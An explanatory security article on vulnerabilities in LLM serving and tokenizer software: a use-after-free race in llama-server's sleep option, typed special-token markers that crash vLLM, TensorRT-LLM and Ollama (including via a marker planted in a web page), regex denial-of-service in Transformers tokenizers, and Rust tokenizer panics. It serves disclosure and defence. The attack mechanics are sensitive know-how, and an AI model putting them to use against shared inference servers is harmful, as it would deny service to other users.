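A large model occupies memory even when nobody is using it. In December 2025, llama-server gained an option, `--sleep-idle-seconds`, that unloads the model after a set idle period and reloads it when the next request arrives. GitHub user ngxson (2025) introduced the option in *server*, a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). One tester reported there that when the server went to sleep with a large model, its use of main memory fell from 43,836 to 442 megabytes and its use of graphics memory from 31,811 to 733.

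The vocabulary is part of the model, so it goes too. A web server handles each request on a worker thread, while llama-server's main loop decides when to sleep. Tokarev and Itach, researchers at the security company Cyera, found that these two can get in each other's way:

| Step | Worker thread | Main loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives a request, checks that the server is awake and releases the lock | Watches for inactivity |
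| 2 | Parses the body of the request, which takes time if it is large | Reaches the time limit and starts to put the server to sleep |
| 3 | Is still parsing | Frees the model and its vocabulary |
| 4 | Tokenizes the text using the vocabulary's old address | Waits for new work |

In step 4 the program may crash, or it may read whatever now occupies that memory. This is a use-after-free caused by a race, meaning the outcome depends on which thread acts first. The worker's check in step 1 was correct at the time, but nothing ensured that its result still held at step 4.

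llama.cpp's *server-context.cpp*, the source file as it stood in early 2026, contains the function that frees the model. It clears the stored addresses of the model and of its working state, but not the address of the vocabulary. A comment above these variables permits other code to use them only while the server is awake. The comment is right, but a comment can't stop a thread that is already running. Clearing the vocabulary's address as well wouldn't be enough either, because the worker would then try to read from address zero and crash. The worker has to hold a lock, or some other claim on the model, until it has finished tokenizing.

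While writing the feature, ngxson ran into several use-after-free errors during testing, first in the chat-template code. The cause was a broader problem in which some request handlers began work before creating the object that waits for a sleeping server to wake up. ngxson fixed this and added a rule that every handler create the object first. ngxson also merged a separate change to prevent data races from the web server's threads. The rule ensures that the model is available when a handler starts, but the race that Tokarev and Itach found happens later.

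CVE-2026-43631 covers the race in general, and CVE-2026-43632 covers it in six endpoints (addresses to which a client can send a particular kind of request), including those that convert text to IDs, convert IDs to text and count tokens. These endpoints skip the server's task queue and use the vocabulary directly on the worker thread, which according to Tokarev and Itach makes the race easier to exploit. Both flaws exist only if the operator has turned on the sleep option. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* confirms that servers without the option and llama.cpp's command-line tools are not affected.

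### A controlled read, but no takeover

Tokarev and Itach first used AddressSanitizer to confirm that a worker thread used memory after the main thread had freed it. On Linux, they then placed their own data in the freed memory before the worker read it. The tokenizer treated part of this data as an address and tried to read from it. This worked about once in 100 attempts.

That is a controlled read, which is more than a crash because the attacker influences where the program reads next, but it isn't code execution. Tokarev and Itach write that an attacker would still have to find out where things are in the server's memory, despite the randomised addresses, and build a fake vocabulary that the tokenizer could keep reading without crashing. They also found the same approach much harder on macOS. They did report code execution from a similar race in llama.cpp's sample code for Android apps,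 but there the app's log could reveal memory addresses to other code in the same process, whereas someone sending requests to a server from outside has no such log.

The conditions also slow an attacker down, because every attempt requires the server to enter sleep mode. With an idle limit of 60 seconds, 100 attempts take at least 100 minutes, and other users must leave the server idle for most of that time. Many failed attempts crash the server, which an operator might notice, and a restarted server has new random addresses. A quiet internal server that restarts automatically is a much better target than a busy public one.

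The public records describe the flaws less carefully than the researchers do. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server*, from the company that assigned the CVE numbers, describes remote code execution (RCE) as something attackers can do. For the other flaw, MITRE's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) mentions a crash or "potential code execution", which fits the evidence better. In an assessment dated 8 August 2026, included in the MITRE record, CISA noted no exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack.

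It is unclear whether current builds are still vulnerable. The CVE records list builds b7492 to b9060 as affected, but b9060 was the latest build when VulnCheck described the flaws. Tokarev and Itach found both flaws in build b9445 on 1 June 2026, after llama.cpp's maintainers had closed their report without a fix. The maintainers had changed the function that frees the model in May, but they did so to stop a leak of graphics memory.

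Among the Linux distributors in August, Red Hat (2026) listed no fixed version, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) listed the package in version 26.04 as needing evaluation, and Debian's *CVE-2026-43632* gave the status of its packages as undetermined. The only remedy linked in MITRE's *CVE-2026-43631* is a set of patches that the Cyera researchers wrote.

llama.cpp moves fast. By 24 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, it had reached build b12658, more than 3,000 builds after the last test. There appears to be no announced fix from the project and no later test, so a high build number is not evidence of safety. Operators can avoid the question by leaving the sleep option off, as both Red Hat and the researchers advise. Tokarev and Itach add that repeated crashes after idle periods may be a sign of this flaw.

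### Image markers without an image

The easiest attack relies on how models that accept pictures and videos combine them with text. It doesn't require a huge prompt or good timing.

When someone attaches a picture to a question, a separate part of the model converts it into lists of numbers. Special tokens in the prompt mark where the picture belongs, and the engine replaces them with those numbers. The engine also keeps a small table with the dimensions of each picture or video, which it needs to work out the position of every piece. The table should have one row for every picture marked in the prompt.

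A special token also has a written form, a string that anyone can find in the model's public tokenizer files. If a user types that string, many tokenizers convert it to the same token ID that a real attachment would produce. The engine then finds a marker for a picture that doesn't exist. Pengyu Ding, Ziteng Xu and colleagues showed that this can crash several widely used engines in *Token Injection*, a talk at Black Hat Europe in 2025.

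Their first case was vLLM, an open-source engine that serves many users from one copy of a model. They tested it with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts text, pictures and video. To calculate positions, vLLM counted the video markers among the token IDs and ran a loop that many times, reading one row of the table of dimensions on each pass. When a prompt contained one typed marker but no video, the count was one and the table was empty, so the first pass tried to read a row that didn't exist, and that single request crashed the engine.

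In the code that Ding and colleagues show, vLLM writes the marker into the prompt as text when a user attaches a real video, so that marker is the same string as one a user typed. The tokenizer converts both to the same ID, as its designers intended. The mistake comes later, when the engine treats the number of markers as the number of attachments.

Crashing TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine for its own graphics processors, took two requests. Its code read a table of dimensions in a similar loop. The first request left the engine's records in an inconsistent state, and the second crashed the process that controls the graphics processor. One error message came from a check that a request was still in the prompt-reading phase. A later message reported a failed check on the graphics processor itself. After such a failure, a program normally has to restart before it can use the processor again. The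 slides include these fragments of code but not a full explanation of how one error led to the next.

In Ollama, one request to Google's Gemma 3 model caused a segmentation fault, which happens when a program tries to access memory that the operating system has not given it. Ding and colleagues call it an out-of-bounds memory access. This may be more serious than a missing row in a table, but they show no control over which memory the program reads or whether it writes anything. The demonstrated effect for the operator is the same as in vLLM.

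### Whose problem is a typed marker?

Ding and colleagues also tried typed markers on commercial platforms, including Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. In some of the systems they tested the whole engine crashed, and in others only the sender's own request failed. They reported the problem in July and August 2025, and the answers they listed at the conference differed widely:

| Recipient | Response |
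|---|---|
| vLLM | Fixed |
| Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Fixed |
| TensorRT-LLM, Ollama, SGLang, Hugging Face's TGI | None |
| MLX | Not a vulnerability |
| Meta | "Self-Dos" |

SGLang and TGI are also engines for serving models, and MLX is Apple's machine-learning framework. NVIDIA appears twice because it fixed the problem in its service but had not responded about its engine, TensorRT-LLM.

Meta's answer means that attackers only deny service to themselves. That is fair when the failure stays within one request, but if many users share an engine, they all lose their answers when it crashes. Even with perfect separation between users, a marker planted in a web page would make an innocent user's request fail when an application summarises the page.

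Hugging Face's tokenizers have an option that would prevent the conversion by making the tokenizer split the written form of a special token into ordinary pieces, like any other text. Ding and colleagues put the share of open-source models that use it at about zero, and they note on one slide that inference engines won't start with it turned on.

The likely reason is that engines depend on the behaviour the option removes. A chat template writes its own markers into the same string as the user's words, and vLLM does the same for videos. If the tokenizer splits every marker in that string, the genuine ones stop working too. llama.cpp has a similar parameter that controls whether the tokenizer recognises special tokens or treats them as plain text. llama-run sets it to recognise them and passes in the whole prompt, including the user's text.

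To use such an option safely, a program would have to tokenize the user's text separately, with special tokens switched off, and then insert the genuine markers as IDs, which would change how most engines assemble a prompt. Ding and colleagues recommend the simpler measure of removing special tokens from user input, but a filter needs a list of every model's markers and will damage legitimate questions about them. To prevent only the crashes, it should be enough to count the markers of each kind and reject the request if the count differs from the number of attachments, but users could still type the markers that separate one speaker's message from the next.

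Ding and colleagues warn that the problem "may lead to further exploitation" and compare it to SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a user's text as commands. They built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of varied inputs, to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, but found none.

They tested the systems from outside, without seeing what happened in memory. A tester in that position notices a leak only if someone else's text turns up in a response, and could easily miss a small change to another user's conversation. The failed search makes an easy leak less likely, but it is weak evidence against one that requires knowledge of a particular engine's code.

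## Text that exhausts the stack or the processor

The stack overflow that interfered with demonstrating CVE-2025-52566 was itself a vulnerability, and a much easier one to exploit, since a prompt of about 43 kilobytes could crash llama.cpp. Hostile text could instead keep the processor busy for a very long time in some of Transformers' Python tokenizers.

### How a backtracking engine searches

A pre-tokenizer's regular expression is usually a list of alternatives for contractions, words, numbers, punctuation and white space. At each position in the text, the engine tries them from left to right and takes the first one that matches. *Peek2* (Zai and Klampanos, 2026) gives the example of the text "Color : Red". At the first space, the engine tries the alternative for words, which can match the space because a word may include one character in front of it, but fails because the next character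 is a colon rather than a letter. The engine then backtracks, which means it returns to the space and tries the remaining alternatives until the one for punctuation matches the space and the colon together.

The engine has to store every choice it may need to go back to. Some engines do this by recursion. The function that matches one letter calls itself to match the rest of the text, and can't return until the rest has matched or failed. On a long run of letters, thousands of unfinished calls fill the stack. This can happen even when the first attempt would succeed.

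An engine with plenty of stack can still run out of time. Take the pattern `\d*円`, which means any number of digits followed by the character for yen. If the text is "123" with no yen character, the engine takes all three digits, looks for 円, gives back one digit, looks again, and fails after four tests. The pattern `(\d+)*円` matches exactly the same prices, but it has one repetition inside another, so the engine can also divide the digits into groups. It now makes eight tests, after these groupings:

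1. 123
2. 12, 3
3. 12
4. 1, 23
5. 1, 2, 3
6. 1, 2
7. 1
8. no digits

Each additional digit doubles the number. The table also shows the result for the simple pattern when the engine searches a longer text and restarts at each position.

| Digits | Simple pattern, first position only | Simple pattern, every position | Nested pattern, first position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 1,024 |
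| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 31 | 496 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 40 | 41 | 861 | 1,099,511,627,776 |

At 100 million tests per second, the nested pattern would take 11 seconds for 30 digits and about three hours for 40. The number of tests for the simple pattern grows with the square of the length, so it takes 50,000 digits to reach 1.25 billion tests, or 12.5 seconds. Limiting the length of the text works well against quadratic growth but is nearly useless against exponential growth, because no service can refuse a text of 40 characters.

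Engines that follow all the possibilities at once avoid runaway backtracking, but they generally don't support lookahead, a test of the next character that doesn't consume it, which most pre-tokenizer patterns use for white space. Another remedy is the possessive quantifier, a repetition with an extra plus sign that never backtracks over what it has matched. With `\d*+円`, the engine matches the digits, checks once for the yen character and ends the attempt if it's missing.

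l0rinc (2024), in *Add possessive quantifiers to avoid catastrophic backtracking*, made this change to the patterns in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, which runs them on an engine written in Rust. The tests included runs of a million identical characters, and ordinary text also went through about a fifth faster. One case involving white space remained unsolved. The change had come with a cap on backtracking, but OpenAI later removed the cap because it caused problems with some of the company's internal tokenizers.

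### One splitter per pattern in llama.cpp

llama.cpp has hand-written splitters for some pre-tokenizer patterns and runs the others on `std::regex`, the engine in the C++ standard library. The weakness of that engine was no secret. In *std::regex crashes when matching long lines*, a bug report about GNU's version of the library, Hekkelman (2022) complained of crashes on a few hundred characters with complex expressions. Wakely (2022), who had started a rewrite, replied that running out of stack space "is not acceptable" but that the new code still had bugs.

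Qwen2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had no splitter of its own in llama.cpp until April 2026. *unicode : add custom Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault on long input* (nhs000, 2026) added one after a run of about 43,000 identical letters crashed the program. If the program had an eight-megabyte stack, which is common on Linux, each letter used at least 195 bytes of it. At that rate, 5,400 letters would overflow a thread's one-megabyte stack. Someone with no hostile intent who pasted in a long DNA sequence, written as an unbroken run of A, C, G and T, would probably have crashed the program too.

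llama.cpp already had a splitter for Llama 3, whose pattern is almost the same. According to llama.cpp's commit message, the two differ only in how they treat digits. That small difference was enough to send Qwen2's text to `std::regex`. A month later Qwen3.5 needed another splitter, which *unicode,test*, the change that added it, describes as mirroring the one for Qwen2.

| Model family | Part of the pattern for words | Part for numbers | "2026" becomes | Splitter added |
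|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | `\p{L}+` (letters) | `\p{N}{1,3}` (one to three digits) | 202, 6 | Before 2026 |
| Qwen2 | `\p{L}+` | `\p{N}` (one digit) | 2, 0, 2, 6 | April 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 | `[\p{L}\p{M}]+` (letters and combining marks) | `\p{N}` | 2, 0, 2, 6 | May 2026 |

Reusing the Qwen2 splitter for Qwen3.5 would have stopped the crash but changed the tokens. When an accent is a separate character after its letter, Qwen3.5 keeps the two together, while Qwen2's rule for words stops at the accent. A later commit in *unicode,test* is a fix "to include accent marks", and the change also added a test vocabulary with sample texts and their expected tokens.

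Each new model family can therefore reopen the problem. Its publisher chooses a pattern to suit the model's training, and someone adds that pattern to llama.cpp. Unless llama.cpp already has a splitter for exactly that pattern, users' text goes to the recursive engine. In May 2026, llama.cpp's *llama-vocab.cpp* had separate entries for 28 groups of models, plus a default. Some groups share a pattern. Grok 2, for example, uses the same one as Qwen2, so the April repair should protect it too.

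GitHub user aldehir, who also reviewed the Qwen2 repair, had proposed a more general solution in December 2025, after similar trouble with the pattern that OpenAI's gpt-oss models use. The proposal was a Python script of about 1,800 lines that generates a C++ splitter from a pattern. Others in the discussion liked the idea, but the repairs of April and May 2026 still each added a function for a single pattern.

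`std::regex` also lacks Unicode categories such as "letter", so llama.cpp's developers translate the publishers' patterns by hand. A translation can remove a protection in the original. The pattern for BailingMoE, another model family, contains possessive quantifiers, which `std::regex` doesn't support. According to a comment in llama.cpp's source, a developer changed them to ordinary ones "to avoid errors and imatrix hanging" (imatrix is one of the project's tools). The comment starts with "FIXME?", so the developer evidently had doubts.

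### Changing the regex code can break tokenization

Firefox includes llama.cpp with Mozilla's own patches. While preparing an update, Mozilla developer vpollet applied these patches to a fresh copy of llama.cpp and ran the project's tests. Only three tests failed, all for the tokenizer. The developer reported the cause in Mozilla's bug 2048418, *Some models in the Deepseek family cannot be run*. One patch removes `std::wstring`, a string type that can hold a Chinese character as a single unit, and this breaks models with Unicode characters in their pre-tokenizer pattern.

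Without that type, the regular expression has to work on bytes, and a common Chinese character takes three bytes in UTF-8. One of DeepSeek's patterns contains the range 一-龥, which covers thousands of Chinese characters. If the engine reads each end of the range as three separate bytes, the range changes meaning. A colleague agreed to give the bug the second-highest priority "as this is a correctness issue", and it was still open in September 2026. Some models stopped working properly because of a change in how the program stores strings, with no attacker involved.

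Developers are limited in how freely they can replace a dangerous pattern, because the model was trained on text split by a particular pre-tokenizer. A replacement has to reproduce even the original's mistakes. Zai and Klampanos give the example of a quotation that opens with a single quotation mark and the word "Does". The pattern mistakes the mark and the D for a contraction, as in "he'd", and splits the text into "'D" and "oes". Their own pre-tokenizer, Peek2, makes the same split.

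Peek2 replaces the regular expression that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and others use to split text. It sorts characters into seven categories and uses the categories of the next two characters to look up the right alternative in a 49-entry table. With rare exceptions it visits each character once, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. In tests on English, Chinese, program code and mathematics, Zai and Klampanos got the same splits as with the regular expression, up to 2.48 times as fast. They tested ordinary texts, but a replacement meant to withstand attacks also needs to be compared with the original on unusual ones.

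### ReDoS in the Transformers tokenizers

In Transformers, the vulnerable regular expressions were in Python code that cleans up text before or after tokenization. Three tokenizers have CVE records for ReDoS. The scores in the table come from huntr, which pays for reports of bugs in AI software and assigned the CVE numbers.

| CVE | Model | Faulty code | Fixed in version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
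| CVE-2024-12720 | Nougat | `post_process_single()` | 4.48.0 | 5.3 |
| CVE-2025-1194 | GPT-NeoX-Japanese | `SubWordJapaneseTokenizer` | 4.50.0 | 4.3 |
| CVE-2025-6638 | Marian | `remove_language_code()` | 4.53.0 | 5.3 |

The Japanese tokenizer searched text for prices, so that it could replace each one with a single token. Its pattern had to recognise numbers with and without commas, combined with 億 (100 million), 万 (10,000) and 千 (1,000). It began with this block:

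```
((0|[1-9]\d*|[1-9]\d{0,2}(,\d{3})+)*億)*
```

Similar blocks followed for 万, for 千 and for any remaining digits. In each, `[1-9]\d*` matches a number of any length, and the asterisk after the inner bracket repeats it. This nested repetition is the same as in the yen example, so a run of digits with no currency after it makes the engine try every way of dividing the digits. MITRE's *Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in huggingface/transformers* (2025), the record of CVE-2025-1194, describes the growth in matching time as exponential.

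Hugging Face developer Rocketknight1 (2025), in *Fix exploitable regexes in Nougat and GPTSan/GPTJNeoXJapanese*, replaced all of these blocks with a single one:

```
(?:\d,\d{3}|[\d億万千])*
```

Each step of the repaired pattern matches one digit, one of the three signs, or a digit followed by a comma and three more digits. A run of digits can then be divided in only one way, which ends the exponential growth. A search that restarts at every position can still take quadratic time, so a length limit is still necessary.

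The new pattern is also looser. A test script showed that it accepts numbers in an impossible order, like "sixty and one hundred" in English. Rocketknight1 thought this was acceptable, but a reviewer asked for an exact equivalent where possible. The tokenizer now uses a pattern with possessive quantifiers on Python 3.11 and later, which support them, and the looser pattern on older versions. GPTSan, another Japanese model, had the same pattern and got the same fix, although the CVE record doesn't mention it.

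AI tools were of limited help in rewriting these regexes in early 2025. Rocketknight1 first tried OpenHands, an AI coding agent, but its patterns generally weren't equivalent to the old ones, even after many rounds of testing. The list of changes in transformers' *Fix exploitable regexes in Nougat and GPTSan/GPTJNeoXJapanese* includes "Trying deepseek's answer" and, a few steps later, "Just rewrite the whole function myself".

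That function belonged to Nougat, a model that transcribes pages of scientific papers. It looks for lines that look like bullet lists run together. The new version splits the text into lines and runs a few simple tests on each, and a comparison with the old version found no difference in output. Because the function processes the model's output, an attacker would have to submit a page whose transcription contains the harmful text, which is harder than typing it into a prompt.

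The dates of the Nougat repairs don't quite match. MITRE's *Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in huggingface/transformers* (2025), the record of CVE-2024-12720, lists an earlier patch and gives 4.48.0 as the first safe version. Rocketknight1's rewrite was part of the change that fixed the Japanese tokenizer, for which the first safe version is 4.50.0. Either the earlier patch was incomplete or the file contained another dangerous expression, so someone who updated only to 4.48.0 would still have had an exploitable pattern.

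Marian is a family of translation models, some of which expect the text to start with the target language between double angle brackets, such as `>>fr<<` for French. The tokenizer looked for this with the pattern `>>.+<<`. If the closing brackets are missing, the regular expression engine runs to the end of the line, backs up all the way and starts again at the next pair of opening brackets. Because the pattern has no nested repetition, matching time grows at most quadratically with the length of the text. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-6638*, the fix replaced the regular expression with two string functions, `startswith()` to check for the opening brackets and `find()` to locate the closing ones.

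The fix probably also corrected another mistake, because `find()` stops at the first pair of closing brackets. The old pattern continued to the last pair in the line, so if the sentence to be translated also contained such a pair, the tokenizer would have deleted everything before it as part of the language code.

None of the three CVE records gives a measured time. The closest figure is in *6 CVEs and $750*, a blog post by the person who reported the Marian flaw. The reporter used a script to collect 1,049 regular expressions from Transformers and checked them with recheck, a program that detects dangerous patterns and suggests harmful input. Recheck flagged 38. A second script tried the suggested input and counted a pattern as vulnerable if it ran for more than 10 seconds. Two of the inputs shown in the post, for other patterns, are about 55,000 and 190,000 characters long, which suggests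 that the running time grows quadratically. The script ran the patterns in Node.js, which uses a JavaScript engine, so the 10-second figure does not measure Transformers itself.

The severity scores don't reflect how fast processing time grows. It grows exponentially for the Japanese pattern, which has the lowest score of the three because huntr assumed that a user has to do something first. For Marian's milder pattern, Enginsight's *CVE-2025-6638* also lists a score of 7.5 from NIST, the US standards agency. The two scores for that pattern differ only because huntr rates the effect on availability as low and NIST rates it as high. NIST's rating is more convincing unless a service limits the length of its requests, in which case huntr's is.

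### Merging byte pairs in one long piece

Even a safe splitter passes a run of 43,000 letters on as a single piece, which byte-pair encoding then has to merge. The simplest method checks every neighbouring pair, merges the one whose rule has the highest priority, and starts again. If a five-letter word ends up as one token, the method checks 4, 3, 2 and then 1 pair, or 10 in total. For a piece of *n* letters, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the work again grows quadratically.

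A priority queue avoids most of this work by keeping its entries partly sorted, so that a program can always find the best one quickly. llama.cpp's tokenizer first puts every pair that has a merge rule into the queue. It then repeatedly takes out the best pair, merges it, and adds the new pairs that the merged piece forms with its left and right neighbours. It skips older entries that no longer match the text. Each merge adds at most two entries, so the queue receives at most 3(*n* − 1) entries in total.

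| Letters in the piece | Pairs examined by the simple method | Most entries in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 5,997 |
| 43,000 | 924,478,500 | 128,997 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 2,999,997 |

Adding or removing an entry takes some extra comparisons, about 17 for the queue in the third row, but that is small compared with the difference in the totals. The simple method works just as well for short words, so a developer who tests only ordinary prose may never notice how slow it is on long ones. The same problem affected tiktoken, and l0rinc measured the effect of the possessive quantifiers after a separate change for large merges was already in place.

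Long pieces are normal with some newer models. For Google's Gemma 4, llama.cpp splits text only at line breaks and merges everything in between, so a paragraph of 2,000 characters is a single piece. The simple method could examine up to two million pairs for a harmless paragraph of that length, and a long document without line breaks would take as much processor time as an attack.

### Shared servers and private notebooks

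On a private computer, these defects are mostly a nuisance. If someone pastes in a strange text that freezes a notebook or crashes a desktop chat program, they can restart it, and nobody else is harmed.

On a shared server, text from a stranger can cause a failure that affects other users. Safety's *PyPI* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, describes the Marian flaw as exploitable without logging in by anyone who can send text to a service that uses the tokenizer. A slow regular expression in Python can be as bad as a crash while it runs, because Python's standard regular expression engine normally keeps other threads in the same process from running Python code until the match finishes. The graphics processor may sit idle meanwhile, since the text doesn't reach the model.

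An unattended job falls between these two cases. A researcher who tokenizes millions of web pages overnight on a private machine is also processing strangers' text, and one bad page can stop the whole run.

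## What Rust tokenizers prevent and what still fails

Hugging Face's tokenizers library and OpenAI's tiktoken do most of their processing in Rust. Their developers can misjudge a length as easily as the developers of llama.cpp and SentencePiece, but in Rust the mistake usually stops the program before it corrupts memory.

### What the language checks

Some of Rust's checks happen while a program runs, such as the bounds check that causes a panic when an index falls outside an array. The compiler performs others before the program runs. It determines how long each piece of data stays in memory (its lifetime) and rejects code in which a reference could outlive the data. It also rejects code in which one thread could change data while another reads it.

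Rust strings always contain valid UTF-8. A program that converts raw bytes to a string has to check them first, and if any are invalid, it gets either an error or a string with replacement characters in their place.

Safe Rust, meaning code that stays within these rules, would have changed the outcome of most of the memory errors in the C and C++ loaders:

| Mistake in C or C++ | The same mistake in safe Rust |
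|---|---|
| Number of strings times record size wraps round | The standard list type checks the multiplication and panics |
| Sum of tensor sizes wraps round | The sum still wraps in a normal release build, but copying past the end of the small block causes a panic |
| Oversized token passes a signed comparison (CVE-2025-49847) | The comparison is still wrong, but the copy causes a panic |
| Default token ID lies beyond the end of the vocabulary | A panic, or an error if the programmer used a lookup that can return "missing" |
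| One-byte scores treated as four-byte numbers | Safe code can't reinterpret the array, so the loader has to convert the scores or reject the file |
| String lacks a final zero byte (probably CVE-2026-1260) | Strings carry their length, so nothing searches for a zero |
| Server frees the vocabulary during a request | The program doesn't compile unless the worker shares ownership of the vocabulary, which keeps it in memory |

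The programmer determines whether a bad file causes a panic or an orderly rejection. The tokenizers library returns an error if a merge rule includes a token that isn't in the vocabulary, so the calling program can refuse the file. Elsewhere the library uses an index or key without checking that it exists, and panics if it doesn't.

### An out-of-bounds write that never happens

In September 2026, the tokenizers library received a CVE record, CVE-2026-85670, for an out-of-bounds write. According to VulnCheck's *tokenizers BpeBuilder Buffer Overflow via merge token*, which credits George Chen with the discovery, a crafted `tokenizer.json` can trigger the bug as soon as a program loads the file. Rust's bounds check stops the write before it reaches memory outside the buffer, and the library panics. The severity score of 7.1 therefore reflects only a loss of availability.

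A second defect in the same place, a subtraction that can go below zero, also causes a panic. In release builds the length wraps round to a huge number, but both copying steps in the function check their bounds. VulnCheck says this defect might corrupt memory in release builds, but the source code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1* doesn't support that.

The main defect is recent. In docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, the function created a new string each time, which could grow as needed, and a file that now causes the panic would have produced an ordinary error. The newer code reuses one buffer, presumably to save time. OSV's *tokenizers BpeBuilder Buffer Overflow via merge token* (2026) lists all versions up to 0.23.2 as affected, which is too broad for the main defect, although the older code could already panic because of the second defect.

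Neither record names a fixed release. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026), a tracking page, showed no known attacks and no indexed exploit code on 3 December.

### Panics that reach Python

Most people use these libraries from Python. PyO3, which connects Rust code to Python, catches a panic and raises it again as a `PanicException`. Python programmers usually guard against failures by catching `Exception`, but that doesn't catch `PanicException`, which derives from `BaseException`, as `SystemExit` does. A panic in the tokenizer may therefore end a server's worker process even if the server handles every ordinary tokenizer error.

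In a program written entirely in Rust, a panic normally ends only the thread where it happens. It ends the whole program if that thread is the main one, or if the developer has set the program to abort on any panic.

Users of the tokenizers library have run into panics without any attacker:

- In *pyo3_runtime.PanicException*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, someone training a tokenizer with version 0.11.6 got the message "likelihood is NAN. Input sentence may be too long."
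- vberry, in *pyo3_runtime.PanicException*, reported "AddedVocabulary bad split" while using a local copy of FastChat-T5, a published model. The user suspected the tokenizer's construction but didn't know the cause.
- Saving a vocabulary with unused IDs in the middle caused a panic until version 0.12.0, which prints warnings instead, according to Debian's copy of the changelog.

Missing IDs in the vocabulary probably also explain a crash described in Lightrun's *huggingface transformers fast tokenizer converter leads to panicexception*, where saving a converted tokenizer failed with "no entry found for key". A program written in any language will fail on such a vocabulary if it assumes that every ID from 0 to the highest has an entry.

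### Unsafe blocks

Rust lets a programmer mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. The rewritten function in tokenizers 0.23.1 contains one such block, which treats the function's buffer as valid UTF-8 without testing it. The developer explains in a comment why they consider this safe. Version 0.22.2 did the same job without an unsafe block.

The comment has to be right for every file an attacker can write, including files that no training program would produce, and the compiler can't verify it. An ordinary check would add little running time, because this code runs only when the tokenizer loads. The function only looks the string up in the vocabulary and includes it in an error message, which limits the damage if the comment is wrong.

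Searching for the word `unsafe` doesn't find every problem. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tokenizers*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix in version 0.20.2 for an "unsound call of set_var". `set_var` changes an environment variable, which all threads in a process share, and can cause a memory error if another thread reads the environment at the same time. Rust classed the function as safe until its 2024 edition, so a program could call it without an `unsafe` block.

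### C and C++ inside the Rust libraries

The build settings in Hugging Face's tokenizers 0.23.1 enable two components that aren't written in Rust. According to Debian's copy of its build file, tiktoken 0.11.0 has no equivalent of either.

| Task | tokenizers 0.23.1 | tiktoken 0.11.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Oniguruma (C) by default, fancy-regex (Rust) as an option | fancy-regex and regex (both Rust) |
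| Suffix arrays | esaxx (C++) by default | None |
| SentencePiece normalization tables | spm_precompiled (Rust) | None |

The tokenizers library uses C++ code to build a suffix array, a sorted list of all the positions in a text that makes repeated strings quick to find. It needs the array only to train Unigram tokenizers, so loading a downloaded package doesn't run that code.

Oniguruma is much more exposed. A `tokenizer.json` can specify the pre-tokenizer's pattern, which Oniguruma compiles and applies to users' text. The pattern and the text are both untrusted, and both are processed by C code that Rust's checks don't cover.

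Debian's *CVE-2019-13224* describes a use-after-free in Oniguruma 6.9.2 that a crafted pattern could trigger, possibly leading to code execution. It also notes that Oniguruma's flaws often affect optional libraries for Rust. This error was in a function for particular text encodings, and there is no evidence that a tokenizer file could reach it. The 6.5.1 in the tokenizer library's build settings is the version of the Rust wrapper, not of Oniguruma, so that number alone doesn't show whether the library contains the flaw.

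In May 2025, Hugging Face accepted a change by Owen Shepherd that made it easier to build the library with fancy-regex instead. Shepherd wanted to avoid slow builds and breakage after compiler updates, but the option also removes the C engine. The risk of ReDoS remains because both engines backtrack.

PyO3 exchanges data with Python's interpreter, which is written in C. Deps.rs' dependency-check page *Crate tiktoken-rs* reproduces a 2025 advisory about one of PyO3's functions. The function passed Rust strings to C code that expected a zero byte at the end, so the interpreter could read past the end of the string. This resembles the probable cause of CVE-2026-1260, except that this string came from Rust, which has bounds checks. PyO3 has since fixed the function, and nothing indicates that either tokenizer library called it.

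There appears to be no CVE for memory corruption in tokenizers or tiktoken. In March 2026, Snyk's *tokenizers vulnerabilities* listed no direct vulnerabilities in tokenizers, as expected if Rust's checks work. But the listing excludes dependencies such as Oniguruma, so it is not evidence about them. It is also poor evidence about crashes, because users had reported panics for years before one received a CVE number.

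### Too much memory, and wrong answers

Rust doesn't limit how much memory a program can request. The tokenizers library stores every string of a BPE vocabulary twice, in one map from strings to IDs and another from IDs to strings. If a Rust program can't get the memory it needs, it normally aborts without a panic that Python could catch, though the operating system may kill it first.

Users' text takes up memory too, because the library caches how it tokenized earlier pieces. A test release of version 0.20.4 stopped it from caching long pieces. In version 0.23.1 each thread has its own cache, so the total cache size can grow with the number of threads.

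Other Rust parsers have the same weaknesses. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'parsing'*, from a database of vulnerabilities in Rust packages, includes a 3 December 2026 entry for the spreadsheet reader calamine. Crafted files make calamine panic and use unlimited memory.

A memory-safe program can also return the wrong result. Version 0.20.1 of tokenizers fixed a bug described in its release notes as "the most awaited offset issue with Llama". Offsets are the positions of each token in the original text. If a program uses them to black out names in a document, wrong offsets could leave part of a name visible.

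Conversions between number types can also produce wrong results. When tokenizers 0.23.1 reads a vocabulary in an older format, it shortens each token ID to 32 bits without checking that it fits. On the imaginary 8-bit computer, ID 261 would become 5, which may already belong to another token. An attacker gains little from this, because someone who can edit the file can write 5 directly.

### One character, two tokens

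Rust's guarantee that strings are valid UTF-8 conflicts with how most language models produce text, because a token may contain only part of a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all"), which UTF-8 stores as the three bytes E2 88 80 (in hexadecimal). The first byte marks the start of a three-byte character, and the other two can only continue a character. A tokenizer might put E2 88 in one token and 80 in the next.

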